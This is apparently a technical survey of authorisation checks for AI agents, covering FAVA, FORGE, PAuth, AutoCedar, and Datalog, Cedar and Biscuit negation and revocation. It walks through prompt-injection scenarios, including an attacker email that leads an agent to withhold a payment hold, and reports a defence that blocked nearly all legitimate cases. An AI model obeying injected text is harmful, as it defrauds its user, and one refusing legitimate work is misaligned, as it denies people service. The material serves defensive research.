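IntentCap's checker gives stronger protection where a permission copies words from the request, because even if an attacker controls the model, the checker can confirm that the request contains those words. But matching words can't confirm what the user meant, since "pay Northwind" also appears in "Don't pay Northwind until I've checked the invoice."

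Refusing calls by default protects against many of the policy writer's omissions, since the agent can't make a call that no rule permits. Sharma and colleagues argue that errors in PAuth's rules are therefore very unlikely to help an attacker, because a mistaken rule would have to match the attacker's chosen payee and amount. Their argument is plausible for attacks, but not for mistakes that the agent and the policy writer both make.

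One AuthBench task asks the agent to refund $10 the user has just received from a friend. PAuth's rule takes the first incoming $10 payment it finds among the ten most recent transactions and permits a refund to the sender. If a colleague had also sent $10, the rule could select the colleague. If the agent made the same mistake, the rule would let it refund the wrong person. Such shared mistakes seem more likely if similar models derive the rule and carry out the task.

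Refusing by default can also block a lot of legitimate work. In the ASB test with Llama3.3-70B, agents with ToolFence completed 44.3% of tasks under attack. Without the reviews that add missing permissions, they completed 35.8%, which is less than the 40.1% that agents completed with no defence.

User confirmation can catch errors that software can't, because only the user knows what they meant. It works best when the question is specific, such as whether to transfer $301 to Citi. A policy full of text patterns is much harder to judge, and Li and colleagues note that people accept the vast majority of permission prompts. ToolFence spares users most of these prompts by letting a second model decide, but the original objection then applies again.

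PAuth leaves the decision with the user, who must read every request carefully before signing, including any details the agent has filled in. For example, the user has to notice if the agent has replaced "Northwind's March invoice" with "$499" from a forged invoice.

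## Where natural-language instructions resist exact rules

Even a request that the user has read carefully may not determine which calls the agent should make. PAuth could finish only 71 of AuthBench's 100 tasks without extra approval until its designers reworded the other 29. A request can have two meanings, leave out a value, use a vague word, or refer to material that nobody has read yet. In each case, the system could ask the user before starting, begin with a narrower permission than the words might justify, or ask for approval when the agent proposes an action.

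### Four instructions that don't determine a rule

Suppose the user says "pay the Northwind account" but has two, one for electricity and one for gas. One question before the task settles which they mean, if the software has found both accounts. A model that finds only the electricity account may write an exact rule for it without asking. A narrower default doesn't help much, because either account could be the wrong one. Approval at the time of payment works if the screen shows both accounts, but a user thinking of the gas bill may well agree if it shows only "Pay Northwind Electricity $480?"

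"Book a table" has one meaning but leaves out the restaurant, the time and the number of guests. The user could supply these in advance, but they don't know which tables are free, so they may specify something no restaurant can offer. It works better for the user to approve the details later. The agent can search without permission to book, then propose a table for four on Friday at 7.30. This interrupts the user once, and somebody else may take the table before they answer. The system could avoid the interruption by permitting only bookings with free cancellation, though the user might then get a table on the wrong evening.

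A user who tells an agent to "reply to anything urgent" couldn't fully define "urgent" even if asked, so clarification can only replace the word with a rule of thumb. Conseca's sample policy required "urgent" in the subject line, which would exclude a reply to an email titled "Water coming through the ceiling". A safer default lets the agent draft replies but not send them. The user then has to read and approve every draft, and still isn't shown the urgent messages that the agent passed over.

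"Do what Bob's message asks" may be clear once somebody opens the message, but until then nobody can list the calls it requires. A user who reads the message first has done part of the agent's job. As with Alice's to-do list in Progent, the system can permit only reading at first, then ask the user to approve whatever the message requests. The user has to judge whether Bob really sent it and whether they want to do what he asks. Allowing small payments without approval would save some interruptions, but it would also let somebody who forged Bob's email obtain them.

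### What developers write for their agents

Developers who write standing instructions for a coding agent have more time to be precise than somebody dictating an errand. For *FAVA*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected public GitHub repositories of AI-agent projects created or actively maintained in 2026. Each had a CLAUDE.md or AGENT.md file, which tells a coding agent how to behave. They excluded inactive projects, stubs, repositories without code and projects with artificially inflated popularity. They then extracted the statements about what agents may execute and sorted them into categories.

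Zhang and colleagues found rules about the order of steps, such as not committing code before running tests, in 90% of the repositories. Over 40% contained nested or conditional rules, such as allowing internet access only for queries to an official service. These are percentages of repositories, not of rules, and they are only a rough guide because the paper doesn't state how many repositories were analysed, how the categories were assigned, or whether independent coders agreed.

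Many of these rules are precise. A monitor that records test results can exactly enforce the rule about committing, much as FORGE does with security scans. Words such as "unless" and "normally" are harder because they leave room for exceptions. The study is therefore better evidence that a plain list of permitted tools is inadequate than that developers' instructions can't become exact rules.

### From text to FAVA's permission graph

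FAVA, the system that Zhang and colleagues built for such instructions, uses a language model to interpret the text and a solver to make the authorisation check:

1. The model reads the task and any rules that come with it. It fills in a structured form that lists the intent, the assets involved, the actions, the obligations (such as running tests first) and the sinks, meaning places where data may go. Each entry points to the text or event that supports it.
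2. Ordinary code turns the form into a graph. Files and other assets become sources, calls become tool nodes, and outside destinations become sinks. The connections show where data flows and which steps must come first.
3. Labels such as "secret" spread along the connections. Only a transformation that the policy trusts, such as a redaction tool, can change a label. The model can't remove one by claiming that it has written a harmless summary.
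4. Before any action with an outside effect, the solver checks the graph against the policy.

Two typical rules look like this, where v is a step in the graph:

```
grant(v, commit)  implies  seen(tests_passed, v)
not ( label(v, secret)  and  grant(v, net:send) )
```

FAVA can grant permission to commit only if an earlier event has established that the tests passed, and it cannot permit a step that carries secret data to send that data over the network. If the proposed action breaks a rule, the solver returns the path through the graph that breaks it, and FAVA blocks the action. FAVA also blocks an action when the solver finds no violation but the model's form marks the task as sensitive, dangerous or ambiguous. When instructions are unclear, it refuses without asking the user.

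Across 801 test cases, FAVA blocked 98.9% of the unauthorised actions and made the right decision 90.5% of the time. But most of the cases called for a refusal, so a program that refused everything would also have scored well:

| Test set | FAVA's correct decisions | Correct decisions if everything is refused | Legitimate cases FAVA allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OctoBench | 90.8% | 92.6% | 1 of 16 |
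| OpenAgentSafety | 84.4% | 84.4% | 2 of 56 |
| ActPlane, public cases | 100% | 57.1% | 15 of 15 |
| ActPlane, recorded steps | 100% | 60.0% | 76 of 76 |

FAVA had to interpret written tasks on OctoBench and OpenAgentSafety, where it allowed 3 of 72 legitimate cases and did no better overall than refusing every case. Its perfect score on the recorded steps is weak evidence of an ability to interpret instructions, because the benchmark supplied the information FAVA needed to label those steps.

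FAVA's errors mostly came from the model's reading of the text. In one case, an agent had to write an apology that quoted an offensive remark, and FAVA blocked the apology as new abuse. In another, the model missed a repository's requirements about tests and exports, so the solver had no rule to apply and let the action through. The solver took a median of under a millisecond per check, while preparing the graph for an OctoBench task took 18.9 seconds on average. Zhang and colleagues conclude that future work should improve the extraction rather than change the solver's rules.

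### Three standards for a correct translation

FORGE can also use a language model to translate English instructions into Datalog, but Palumbo and colleagues state that this step has no formal guarantee. They recommend checking coverage (every relevant requirement has at least one rule) and faithfulness (the text supports every rule). Further analysis can find contradictions and redundant rules before anyone uses the policy.

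The Datalog policies used in the airline and retail tests of FORGE can miss violations of the written instructions. The airline policy requires the customer's confirmation before an agent changes a booking, but it accepts any confirmation from earlier in the conversation, even one for a different change or reservation. Both businesses' written instructions also limit agents to one tool call at a time, but neither Datalog policy includes that rule. Airline agents made several calls at once in about 34% of the turns in which they used tools, with or without FORGE.

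Rules can also fail when a value is missing. One of FORGE's AgentDojo rules denies a call if any destination in it lacks an approved source. A call with no destination would pass because the rule has nothing to check, so Palumbo and colleagues added another rule that denies calls with a blank destination.

A translated rule can be valid code, give the right answers on a set of test requests, or permit exactly the requests its author wants to permit. Validity is the easiest to check and the least informative, since a compiler accepts `amount <= 5000` even if the author meant `amount <= 500`. Some recent systems, including *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026), translate English into executable Rego. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) gives Rego's readability as a reason for choosing it, because people without technical training can then help check the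 result, though they would still have to notice errors such as 5000 in place of 500.

Test requests can miss that zero too, as in the earlier Cedar example. If the model that misread an instruction also writes the tests, the tests may repeat the mistake in the rule. *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (2026) avoids this by comparing each model's structured version of a policy change request with an expected answer. The share of exact matches ranged from 24.2% to 96.9% across models, and only the most capable models translated abstract requests reliably.

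Equivalence is the strictest standard. Two Cedar policies are equivalent if they permit exactly the same requests, and a solver can decide this for the part of the language it supports. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, compared generated policies with 200 independently prepared reference policies. Policies that a model wrote directly from the requirements were equivalent to the reference in 132 cases (66.0%). AutoCedar raised this to 178 (89.0%) by having a reviewer, either a person or another model, approve small parts of the interpretation of the requirements before the model wrote the policy. In an earlier study with a different method, Vatsa and others found equivalence rates of 45.8% for models without extended reasoning and 93.7% for reasoning models.

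Vatsa and colleagues also tested 316 access requests based on written requirements from healthcare, education and conference management. AutoCedar decided 268 correctly and direct generation 109. Some failures occurred because the generated vocabulary couldn't express the request. In another test, which supplied formal requirements, AutoCedar satisfied them in all 221 tasks. The hard part therefore seems to be working out what the requirements mean. *RAISE* (2026) uses symbolic evaluation to train models to write Cedar, but it gives the model a detailed requirement and a matching vocabulary, so part of that work is already done.

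### A valid rule for the wrong band

Vatsa and colleagues use the example of a musician who shares her new album through a web app. Band members may download any track, the producer may also download any track, and nobody may download a track that is under embargo. A model might translate the permission for band members like this:

```
permit (
  principal is User,
  action == Action::"downloadTrack",
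  resource is Track
) when { principal.role == "band member" };
```

This is valid Cedar and reads much like the original sentence, but it lets a member of any band download the album. The correct condition checks for membership of the band that made it:

```
resource.album.band.members.contains(principal)
```

A solver can find some mistakes in such a policy. Suppose the model also leaves out the embargo. AutoCedar has already used the approved requirements to calculate a "ceiling", the most that the final policy may allow. The solver compares the policy with the ceiling and returns a request that the policy permits but the ceiling doesn't, such as a band member downloading an embargoed track. The model then uses this counterexample to tighten the policy. A "floor", the least that the policy must allow, exposes policies that are too strict, such as one that shuts out the producer.

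But the solver can't find the mistake about bands if the ceiling relies on the same role. That version of the vocabulary records whether a user is a band member, but not which band they belong to. The solver therefore can't represent a request from a member of another band, so it finds that the policy and the ceiling agree. This is why AutoCedar asks the reviewer to approve the vocabulary first. In the run that Vatsa and colleagues describe, the model chose the correct version by itself, but a reviewing model might accept the wrong one, and only the musician knows for certain which people she meant. The Northwind errand has the same risk, because a rule for "my accountant" that checks only job titles would let the agent send the receipt to any accountant in the user's contacts.

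The word "also" in the sentence about the producer is ambiguous too. It probably adds the producer to the people who may download tracks, but it could mean that a band member must be the producer as well. If each reading were written as a policy, a solver could find a request that one policy allows and the other denies, such as one from a producer who isn't in the band. The musician would find it much easier to answer a question about that person than to compare two policies. AutoCedar asks a similar question when the requirements don't say whether a list of permitted cases is complete.

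### Leaving "urgent" to a model

A clearer vocabulary doesn't help when the author has no exact boundary in mind. The system can instead let a language model judge each case and use the answer in a formal rule:

```
allow(A) :-
  reply(A, Msg),
  from_known_contact(Msg),
  llm_check("Does this message need an answer today?", Msg).
```

Datalog applies this rule exactly, but the answer from `llm_check` may be wrong, and it may change if the model reads the same message again.

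FORGE includes a function of this kind. Palumbo and colleagues tried it in OpenClaw, where they gave a man named Alex separate agents for his private life, his manager, his project team and a client. The manager's agent asks the private agent when Alex is free. The first answer mentions doctor's appointments, dinner with his parents and stress over a failed client pitch. A model judges that the text gives reasons for Alex's absence, so FORGE blocks it. The private agent then rewrites the answer using only the rejected text and the objection, without Alex's messages, so it can't add further details from them. The second version gives only the times.

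If the judging model overlooked a cleverly worded reference to a doctor, FORGE would pass the information on. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how often this would happen under attack. For details of an unreleased product, they use a rule that doesn't rely on a model. The project agent can share those details with the client only after the system has recorded a vice-president's approval, regardless of wording.

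Model judgements also don't come with logical relations between them. In *Agents as Software*, Barke and Murali (2026) discuss conditions such as "rotten food" and "busy intersection", which software can check by asking a model or having it write a program. They argue that researchers still lack a developed formal account of how such conditions imply, exclude or revise one another. A model might judge a message both urgent and safe to leave until next week, and Datalog would detect no contradiction unless somebody had written a rule against the combination. Palumbo and colleagues suggest that future policies could account for the model's uncertainty, whereas current ones reduce every judgement to true or false.

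For now, it seems safest to use the model's judgement only to narrow a permission that exact conditions already limit. With the rule above, a stranger who writes "URGENT" gets no reply, because only people on a contact list count as known contacts. If the model misjudges a colleague's message, the colleague gets an unnecessary reply or waits longer for a necessary one.

### Natural language as an aid

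South and colleagues favour a similar division for agents' permissions in general. They argue that most people find plain language easier to write than formal rules, and that it can express distinctions that depend on context. It suits open-ended tasks such as drafting a financial report, which are hard to describe as a list of operations. It can also govern actions that consist of language, such as a conversation with another agent.

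They object that terms such as "sensitive data" and "private emails" mean different things in different contexts, and that the problem gets worse when two instructions conflict. They conclude that natural language isn't reliable enough to be the only policy. They would use structured rules to control which files, accounts and other resources the agent can reach, because software can enforce these rules without interpreting anything. But structured rules can become very long and often need rewriting for each new system.

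To make exact rules easier to write, a model would translate the user's words into rules and the user would review the result. In one example, the user lets the agent work in the directories for "projectAlpha" but not in financial folders, and the model turns this into a rule that excludes a folder called "financials2023". If the project also had a folder called "payroll", the rule wouldn't exclude it, and the user would have to notice. South and colleagues leave tests of such translations to future work and warn that people who see too many prompts may start approving them without reviewing them properly.

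### Whether people correct permissions or wave them through

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested the human part of such arrangements by putting 113 people without professional software backgrounds in charge of a simulated agent for a day. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved or refused every action themselves, and others had a model review the actions. A third group set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

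The group with standing rules blocked the least overreach. Its rate was 20.1 percentage points below that of the people who decided each action and 14.5 points below the model reviewer's. The rules reduced prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 per person, but they didn't reliably reduce total time once Yan included the time spent setting them up.

Participants mostly used the rules to postpone the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they were prompted about most of the overreach. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in that group, participants had approved 133, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

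These figures don't prove that people approved out of habit, since some may have read the prompt and liked the idea even though it wasn't part of the task. The three designs also differed in several ways, so we can't tell from the study why people with fewer prompts approved more overreach. Participants might also have been more careful with their own money. Still, the result is evidence against relying on later approval to repair a loose instruction.

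Standing rules of this kind also need software to recognise which tools spend, send or delete. In a separate test, Yan had a model classify 100 unfamiliar tools from their descriptions. It agreed with human annotators on the main action for 90.0% of the tools, and on the complete set of actions for 69.0%. The test deliberately included difficult tools, so agreement may be higher in ordinary use. Still, a "never delete" rule won't stop a tool that can delete if the model has confidently labelled it harmless.

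Software practitioners also appear to vary in how closely they watch an agent. In the interviews and survey behind *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), their attention depended on how risky the task felt and how much they trusted the agent, as well as on time and fatigue. They often understood agents mainly through what they could see. When deciding on permissions, they cared about whether an action matched what they wanted, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened.

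If software predicted people's decisions, they would be spared the prompts. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) studied how users make these decisions so that software could predict them. However, a system that learned from approvals like those in Yan's study could also learn to approve overreach.

Improving the prompt shown to the user might help more than improving the prediction. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends separating what an agent may do from what the user asked for, and a prompt could show both, such as "Delete 40 old emails? You asked only for a reply to Bob." Repeating Yan's experiment with that second sentence added would show whether it changes people's answers.

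## Exceptions, defaults and missing information

A clear instruction can still be hard to enforce if it contains an exception. Suppose the user disputes one of Northwind's charges and tells the agent, "Pay Northwind's invoices unless I've put them on hold." The meaning of "on hold" is clear because the billing service records holds. But the payment server must establish that no hold exists, and if it has no record of one, it can't determine whether the user never placed a hold or the record never arrived.

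### Why leaving out a credential usually gains nothing

The earlier payment rules had only positive conditions, which makes them monotone. To define this exactly, write Cn(G) for everything that follows from a set of facts G under some fixed rules. The rules are monotone if, for all sets of facts G and H,

G ⊆ H implies Cn(G) ⊆ Cn(H)

In words, if H contains all the facts in G and perhaps more, every conclusion of G is also a conclusion of H.

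An agent that builds its own proof from positive rules gains nothing by withholding evidence. If H is all the true, signed statements that bear on a payment, and G is the part the agent sends, any permission that follows from G also follows from H. The server can therefore grant that permission without checking whether G is complete.

Monotone rules need no protection against missing statements, but macaroons need their signature chain because an agent could gain a lot by dropping a caveat from a token.

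### Withholding a hold

The exception for holds adds a negated condition. In a shortened version of the payment rules, with S for the supplier:

```
allow(S) :- invoice(S), not on_hold(S).
```

The server's answer now depends on a fact that the agent would rather not send:

| Facts the server receives | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| `invoice(northwind)` | `allow(northwind)` |
| `invoice(northwind)`, `on_hold(northwind)` | No permission |

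The second set of facts contains the first, but lacks its conclusion, so the rule is non-monotone.

Suppose the payment server relies on the agent to collect the signed records. The billing service gives the agent the March invoice and a hold dated this morning. An attacker then emails the agent, claiming that the hold is out of date and telling it to send only the invoice, and the agent complies. The server checks the signature on the invoice, finds no `on_hold` fact, and pays, even though nothing was forged and every statement it received is true. The same could happen without an attacker if the agent summarised its notes during a long task and lost the line about the hold.

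Not every negated condition is dangerous. Palumbo and colleagues give this rule for FORGE, here in the notation of the payment rules:

```
deny(A) :- protected_call(A), not has_approval(A).
```

An agent that withholds an approval only gets its own call refused, but a missing fact is dangerous when it can turn a refusal into a permission.

For this reason, *Beyond Proof of Possession* (Gallo, 2026) leaves negation out of a general language for authorisation conditions, but allows it where the checking program has all the information it needs. For example, a server that has verified who requested a payment and who approved it can safely test that they are different people. But if the organisation chart is stored elsewhere, testing that one person does not supervise another is unsafe, because missing evidence would count in the requester's favour.

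### Attribute-hiding attacks

In attribute-based access control, a request is a set of named values, such as the requester's role and employer. Crampton and Morisset (2012), in *PTaCL*, describe "attribute-hiding attacks", in which a requester withholds some of these values to get a better decision. In their example, company A lets its employees read a confidential file unless they also work for its competitor, company B. The server refuses a request that lists both employers but allows it if the requester leaves out B.

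The policy language PTaCL counters this by distinguishing a value that doesn't match from one that is missing. When a value is missing, the server evaluates the request both as if the condition had matched and as if it hadn't, and allows the request only if every result is "allow". The preprint *PTaCL* (2011) proves that, under certain restrictions on the conditions, hiding information can add possible decisions but never remove any. A requester who gets a clear "allow" for a partial request would therefore have got one for the full request.

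Suppose the billing service gives each supplier a single status, either "active" or "on hold". If the agent leaves out Northwind's status, the server checks both possible values and refuses the payment. If the status is instead a list of labels, such as "approved", "monthly" and "on hold", the agent can remove "on hold" and leave the other labels. The server then pays, because the list doesn't contain "on hold" and nothing appears to be missing. The preprint's proof excludes this case by assuming that whoever supplies an attribute returns either all its values or none, but the preprint acknowledges that partial hiding is hard to detect or prevent. The billing service could make the assumption true by signing the whole list as one statement instead of signing each label separately.

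Software can also check a policy for these weaknesses before anyone uses it. *Automated Certification of Authorisation Policy Resistance* (Griesmayer and Morisset, 2013) presents a tool that first searches for a request in which hiding information helps the requester. If it finds none, it searches for a machine-checked proof that no such request exists.

### A test for policy languages

Tschantz and Krishnamurthi (2006), in *Towards Reasonability Properties for Access-Control Policy Languages*, earlier proposed a similar test for whole languages. They call a language safe if adding information to a request never turns a permission into a refusal. A server using a safe language avoids granting undue access as long as the request contains no false statements, whereas with an unsafe language the request must also be complete.

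They show how much depends on the meaning of "not" with a small university policy, adapted from work by Joseph Halpern and Vicky Weissman:

1. Faculty members may assign grades.
2. Students may not assign grades.
3. Anyone who is not a faculty member may enrol in courses.

A student asks to enrol, and the request doesn't mention whether the student is also a faculty member. There are at least three ways to decide:

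- The server treats "faculty member" as false because the request doesn't list it, and allows the enrolment.
- The server needs an explicit statement that the student is not a faculty member. It finds none, so rule 3 doesn't apply.
- The server reasons that a student who was also a faculty member would be both allowed and forbidden to assign grades. Since that is a contradiction, the student can't be a faculty member, and the server allows the enrolment.

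The first approach is unsafe because a faculty member could enrol by omitting that fact. The third is safe, but nobody can predict its answer without considering all three rules together.

XACML, a standard policy language, fails the test even in a simplified form. Tschantz and Krishnamurthi give a policy that lets everybody except doctors read a log. A request that doesn't state the requester's role succeeds, and adding the role "doctor" makes it fail.

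Tschantz and Krishnamurthi call a method of combining rules monotone if adding a rule can never turn a permission into a refusal. A method in which denials override permits isn't monotone, often deliberately, since a company that adds a rule against paying new suppliers wants to stop some payments. Their paper accordingly presents these properties as ways to describe a language, not as requirements. For an agent that chooses which facts to send, safety matters more than monotonicity, because the agent controls the request but not the rules.

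### How a program concludes that something is false

The rule for holds uses negation as failure, which treats a statement as false if the program can't derive it from the available facts. This relies on the closed-world assumption, that the program can derive every true statement from those facts. The assumption is reasonable for a bank's list of its own accounts. If account 900 isn't on the list, the bank has no such account. The assumption is unreasonable for a bundle of records an agent has put together.

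Negation as failure can also depend on missing rules. Suppose the server finds no hold on Northwind today, and tomorrow the company adds a rule that puts a hold on any supplier under investigation. The same facts may then support the opposite answer. Gheorghiu (2026), in *Verification of Robust Properties for Access Control Policies*, observes that extending the policy can overturn any conclusion that rests on something being unprovable, and proposes a stronger kind of negation for conclusions that must survive such changes.

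Even with complete facts, a program with negation needs an order in which to evaluate its rules. If the server tested `not on_hold(northwind)` before it had finished deriving holds, it might allow a payment too early. Stratified negation prevents this by sorting the rules into layers:

```
% layer 1
on_hold(S) :- disputed(S).
on_hold(S) :- owned_by(S, T), on_hold(T).

% layer 2
allow(S)   :- invoice(S), not on_hold(S).
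```

The server finishes layer 1 before it starts layer 2. If Northwind's parent company is in dispute, the server derives the hold on Northwind before it considers the invoice. Each layer negates only statements that lower layers have settled, so the server can evaluate it like ordinary positive Datalog. Each layer therefore produces exactly one set of conclusions, and so does the whole program. FORGE's policies use this form of negation.

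Some programs can't be sorted in this way:

```
p :- not q.
q :- not p.
```

Here, whether p is true depends on q, and whether q is true depends on p. The usual way to interpret such programs is through stable models. A stable model is a set of conclusions that the rules reproduce exactly if we assume everything outside the set is false. The set {p} is stable because assuming q is false gives p, and no rule then gives q. By the same reasoning, {q} is stable. The empty set isn't stable, because the rules produce both p and q when both are assumed false, and neither is {p, q}, because the rules produce nothing when both are true.

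The program therefore has two stable models and gives no basis for choosing between them. If p means "pay Northwind" and q means "ask the user first", the program doesn't determine whether the server should make the payment or ask first.

### "Normally permitted"

People often state a general rule and expect it to have exceptions. AOPL, the Authorization and Obligation Policy Language, which Michael Gelfond and Jorge Lobo designed in 2008, can express this directly. As Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, explain, its rules are either strict or defeasible, and a defeasible rule contains the word "normally" and may have exceptions. The user's instruction could become:

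```
d1: normally  permitted(pay(S))  if invoice(S)
d2: normally ¬permitted(pay(S))  if on_hold(S)
prefer(d2, d1)
```

The symbol ¬ is an explicit "not". The conclusion `¬permitted(pay(northwind))` means that a rule forbids the payment, which is stronger than failing to find permission.

If Northwind has sent an invoice and isn't on hold, only d1 applies, and it permits the payment. If Northwind has sent an invoice but is on hold, both defaults apply and conflict. The last line gives priority to d2, so the policy forbids the payment.

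Without that line, the policy is ambiguous. AOPL gets its meaning from a translation into answer set programming, a form of logic programming based on stable models, which it calls answer sets. Roughly, the two defaults become:

```
permitted :- invoice, not overridden(d1), not forbidden.
forbidden :- on_hold, not overridden(d2), not permitted.
```

When the invoice and the hold both exist and neither default overrides the other, these rules reduce to the program with p and q. One answer set permits the payment and the other forbids it. The preference adds the rule `overridden(d1) :- on_hold`, which disables the first line and leaves one answer set. Tummala and Inclezan call a policy categorical if it always has exactly one answer set. They consider only categorical policies and regard ambiguity as a likely sign of a mistake. A payment server could handle an ambiguous policy by allowing only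 payments that every answer set permits.

Exceptions can have exceptions too. The user might still want to pay a disputed bill if Northwind is about to cut off the electricity:

```
d3: normally permitted(pay(S)) if cutoff_due(S)
prefer(d3, d2)
```

A strict rule against paying suppliers on hold wouldn't allow this, because strict rules always override the defaults they conflict with.

Preferences don't settle every conflict. An AOPL policy can also include obligations, such as a duty to pay any bill due today. If Northwind is on hold and its bill is due today, the policy may both require and forbid the payment. Preferences can rank authorisation rules against each other, and obligations against each other, but they can't rank an authorisation rule against an obligation.

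The flexibility of answer sets also makes them harder to compute. Stratified Datalog keeps the polynomial running time of positive Datalog. For programs that may have several answer sets, deciding whether any exists is NP-complete, even with fixed rules, and confirming that a permission holds in all of them is coNP-complete. All known methods for such problems take exponential time in the worst case. If 20 suppliers each had an unresolved conflict like Northwind's, the policy would have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, answer sets. A solver doesn't have to list them all to decide about one supplier, and small policies are usually quick to solve, but a server that must answer before every payment benefits from a guaranteed limit on running time.

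When the author already knows the priorities, stratified Datalog is often enough. The three defaults about Northwind fit into layers if `blocked` comes before `allow`:

```
blocked(S) :- on_hold(S), not cutoff_due(S).
allow(S)   :- invoice(S), not blocked(S).
allow(S)   :- cutoff_due(S).
```

Researchers have mostly used AOPL to help agents take rules into account when planning, rather than to block actions that break them. Tummala and Inclezan attach penalties to violations, so that a self-driving car in an emergency can choose the plan that breaks the least serious rules. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) applies this approach to nurse scheduling, where a plan that breaks a strict rule receives a penalty but remains possible. An enforcement point for payments would have to refuse any payment that breaks a strict rule.

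### Revocation depends on missing information

Revoking a permission creates the same logical problem as placing a supplier on hold:

```
valid(T) :- issued(T), not revoked(T).
```

*Nonmonotonicity, User Interfaces, and Risk Assessment in Certificate Revocation* (Li and Feigenbaum, 2001) identifies nonmonotonicity as a major source of difficulty in certificate revocation. A server needs complete information about revocations to conclude that nobody has revoked a certificate. The information must also be current because revocations accumulate, and no distributed system can deliver perfectly current information to everybody.

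Their solution is to put dates into the statements. "This certificate is valid" can become false, but "at 9:00, the issuer believed that this certificate would be valid until 18:00" stays true forever. A later status check adds another permanent truth, such as "at 14:00, the issuer still believed it". The server then accepts a certificate at time t if

start ≤ t ≤ end and f ≥ t − d

where f is the latest time at which the issuer is known to have stood by the certificate, and d is the greatest age that the server will tolerate. If d is ten minutes and the last confirmation came at 14:00, the server accepts the certificate at 14:07 but not at 14:12.

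If the user revokes the permission at 14:03, the server still accepts it at 14:07. The server has drawn no false conclusion, since the issuer did stand by the certificate at 14:00. Li and Feigenbaum treat the remaining gap as a risk to manage, and argue that each server should set d to suit its own risks. A payment server might choose ten seconds, while a calendar server might choose a day.

The form of the revocation data also affects whether the server can detect missing information. From a dated list of all revoked certificates, the server can infer that any certificate not listed had not been revoked as of that date. If a new list doesn't arrive, the server can detect from the date that its copy is too old. But if revocations are sent as individual notices and one is lost, the server can't detect the loss.

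Li and Feigenbaum also advise against letting issuers put certificates on hold and later reactivate them. If revocation is permanent, a single date is enough to show whether a certificate had been revoked at any given time. With holds, an auditor checking whether the March payment was proper needs a record of every earlier change to the certificate's status. They recommend revoking the certificate and issuing a new one later instead. For Northwind, the user could cancel the agent's permission to pay, then grant a new one after the dispute.

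Revocation is harder still without a central server. Local-first software keeps a copy of shared data on each device and synchronises the copies later. *Towards System-Oriented Formal Verification of Local-First Access Control* (2026) describes how permissions in such a system can only accumulate if members cannot revoke them. Once members can revoke permissions, a revocation that arrives late can change whether an earlier event counts as authorised. The software can undo an edit to a shared document, but a bank may be unable to recover a payment.

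### Testing four remedies

Suppose that at 14:00 the billing service signs a statement that Northwind is not on hold. The user places a hold at 14:03. At 14:07, the agent asks the server to pay and withholds any record that would prevent the payment.

| Remedy | What the server assumes | Result at 14:07 |
|---|---|---|
| The server reads the billing service's list of holds itself | The list is complete and current | Refuses |
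| The server requires a signed statement of no hold, at most 10 minutes old | The billing service checked a complete list, and a 10-minute gap is tolerable | Pays |
| The issuer grants permissions for 5 minutes, most recently at 14:00 | The issuer checks for holds before each renewal | Refuses, but would have paid at 14:04 |
| A deny rule for holds overrides permits | The hold record reaches the server | Pays |

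It works best for the server to read the list directly, because the agent then can't leave out a hold. The rule still contains `not on_hold(S)`, but it now applies to a list whose owner vouches for its completeness. The list can still be incomplete if the user told the accountant about a hold and the accountant never entered it. And if the server's software turns a network error into an empty list, the server finds no holds and pays. The server must therefore treat a failed lookup as "unknown" and refuse the payment. As with cancellations, it must also read the list in the same step as the payment.

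The signed statement makes the rule positive again:

```
allow(S) :- invoice(S), billing says no_hold(S, T), recent(T).
```

At any given moment, an agent that withholds the statement only harms its own request. But the billing service still had to search a complete list to establish the negation before it signed, so the closed-world assumption has moved from the payment server to the billing service. The statement also goes out of date. If the agent has both the 14:00 statement and the 14:03 hold, it can send only the statement and get the payment through until 14:10.

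Li and Feigenbaum make the same objection to an earlier system, Query Certificate Manager, in which a certificate could state that an item was not on a list. Adding certificates always led to more conclusions, but the certificates could become false. Tschantz and Krishnamurthi question whether a negative certificate expresses absence, since one person could have both a positive and a negative certificate for the same attribute.

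A permission that expires quickly can also serve as the statement about holds. The agent can't extend it by hiding information, because it lapses unless the issuer renews it. But the issuer has to check for holds before each renewal. If it extends the old permission without checking, the short expiry provides no evidence about Northwind's status.

A deny rule takes precedence when the server has both the invoice and the hold, but it can't take effect if the hold is withheld. *Beyond Policy Engines* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the equivalent problem with whole policies. If one policy permits an action and another forbids it, but the software that gathers the policies passes on only the first, even a flawless policy engine returns "allow".

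Wang and colleagues, who work for the security company Havenlon, propose a remedy that uses an independent source to determine which policies must take part, and allows the action only when all of them have. This makes a missing or expired policy detectable. They tested the idea on 72 scenarios with Open Policy Agent and Cedar. A later review found a fault that these scenarios had missed. The program could still approve an otherwise valid payment request after a required field, the target of the proposal, had been removed.

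### Negation in Biscuit and Cedar

Biscuit's rules can't put "not" in front of a fact. They can negate a true-or-false expression, such as a comparison of two amounts, which is harmless when the server has both values. The server's policies can also use `deny if`, and version 3.3 of Biscuit's rule language added `reject if`, a check that fails when it finds a match:

```
reject if on_hold("Northwind");
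```

This works if the server supplies the hold. If the agent is supposed to attach a hold record signed by the billing service, it can leave the record out, and the check then finds no match and passes. A safer check requires a statement that the billing service has signed and that hasn't expired:

```
check if no_hold("Northwind", $until), time($now), $now < $until
  trusting ed25519/BILLING_KEY;
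```

Cedar has no negation as failure over derived facts, because its policies don't derive facts. It offers a "not" operator for true-or-false expressions, `unless` clauses and `forbid` policies. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) cites a result by Iyer and others that negated conditions and deny rules are not interchangeable, and that the choice between them limits what a policy model can express. In Cedar, they also behave differently when information is missing:

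```
// A
forbid (principal, action == Action::"send_payment", resource)
when { context.onHold };

// B
permit (principal, action == Action::"send_payment", resource)
unless { context.onHold };
```

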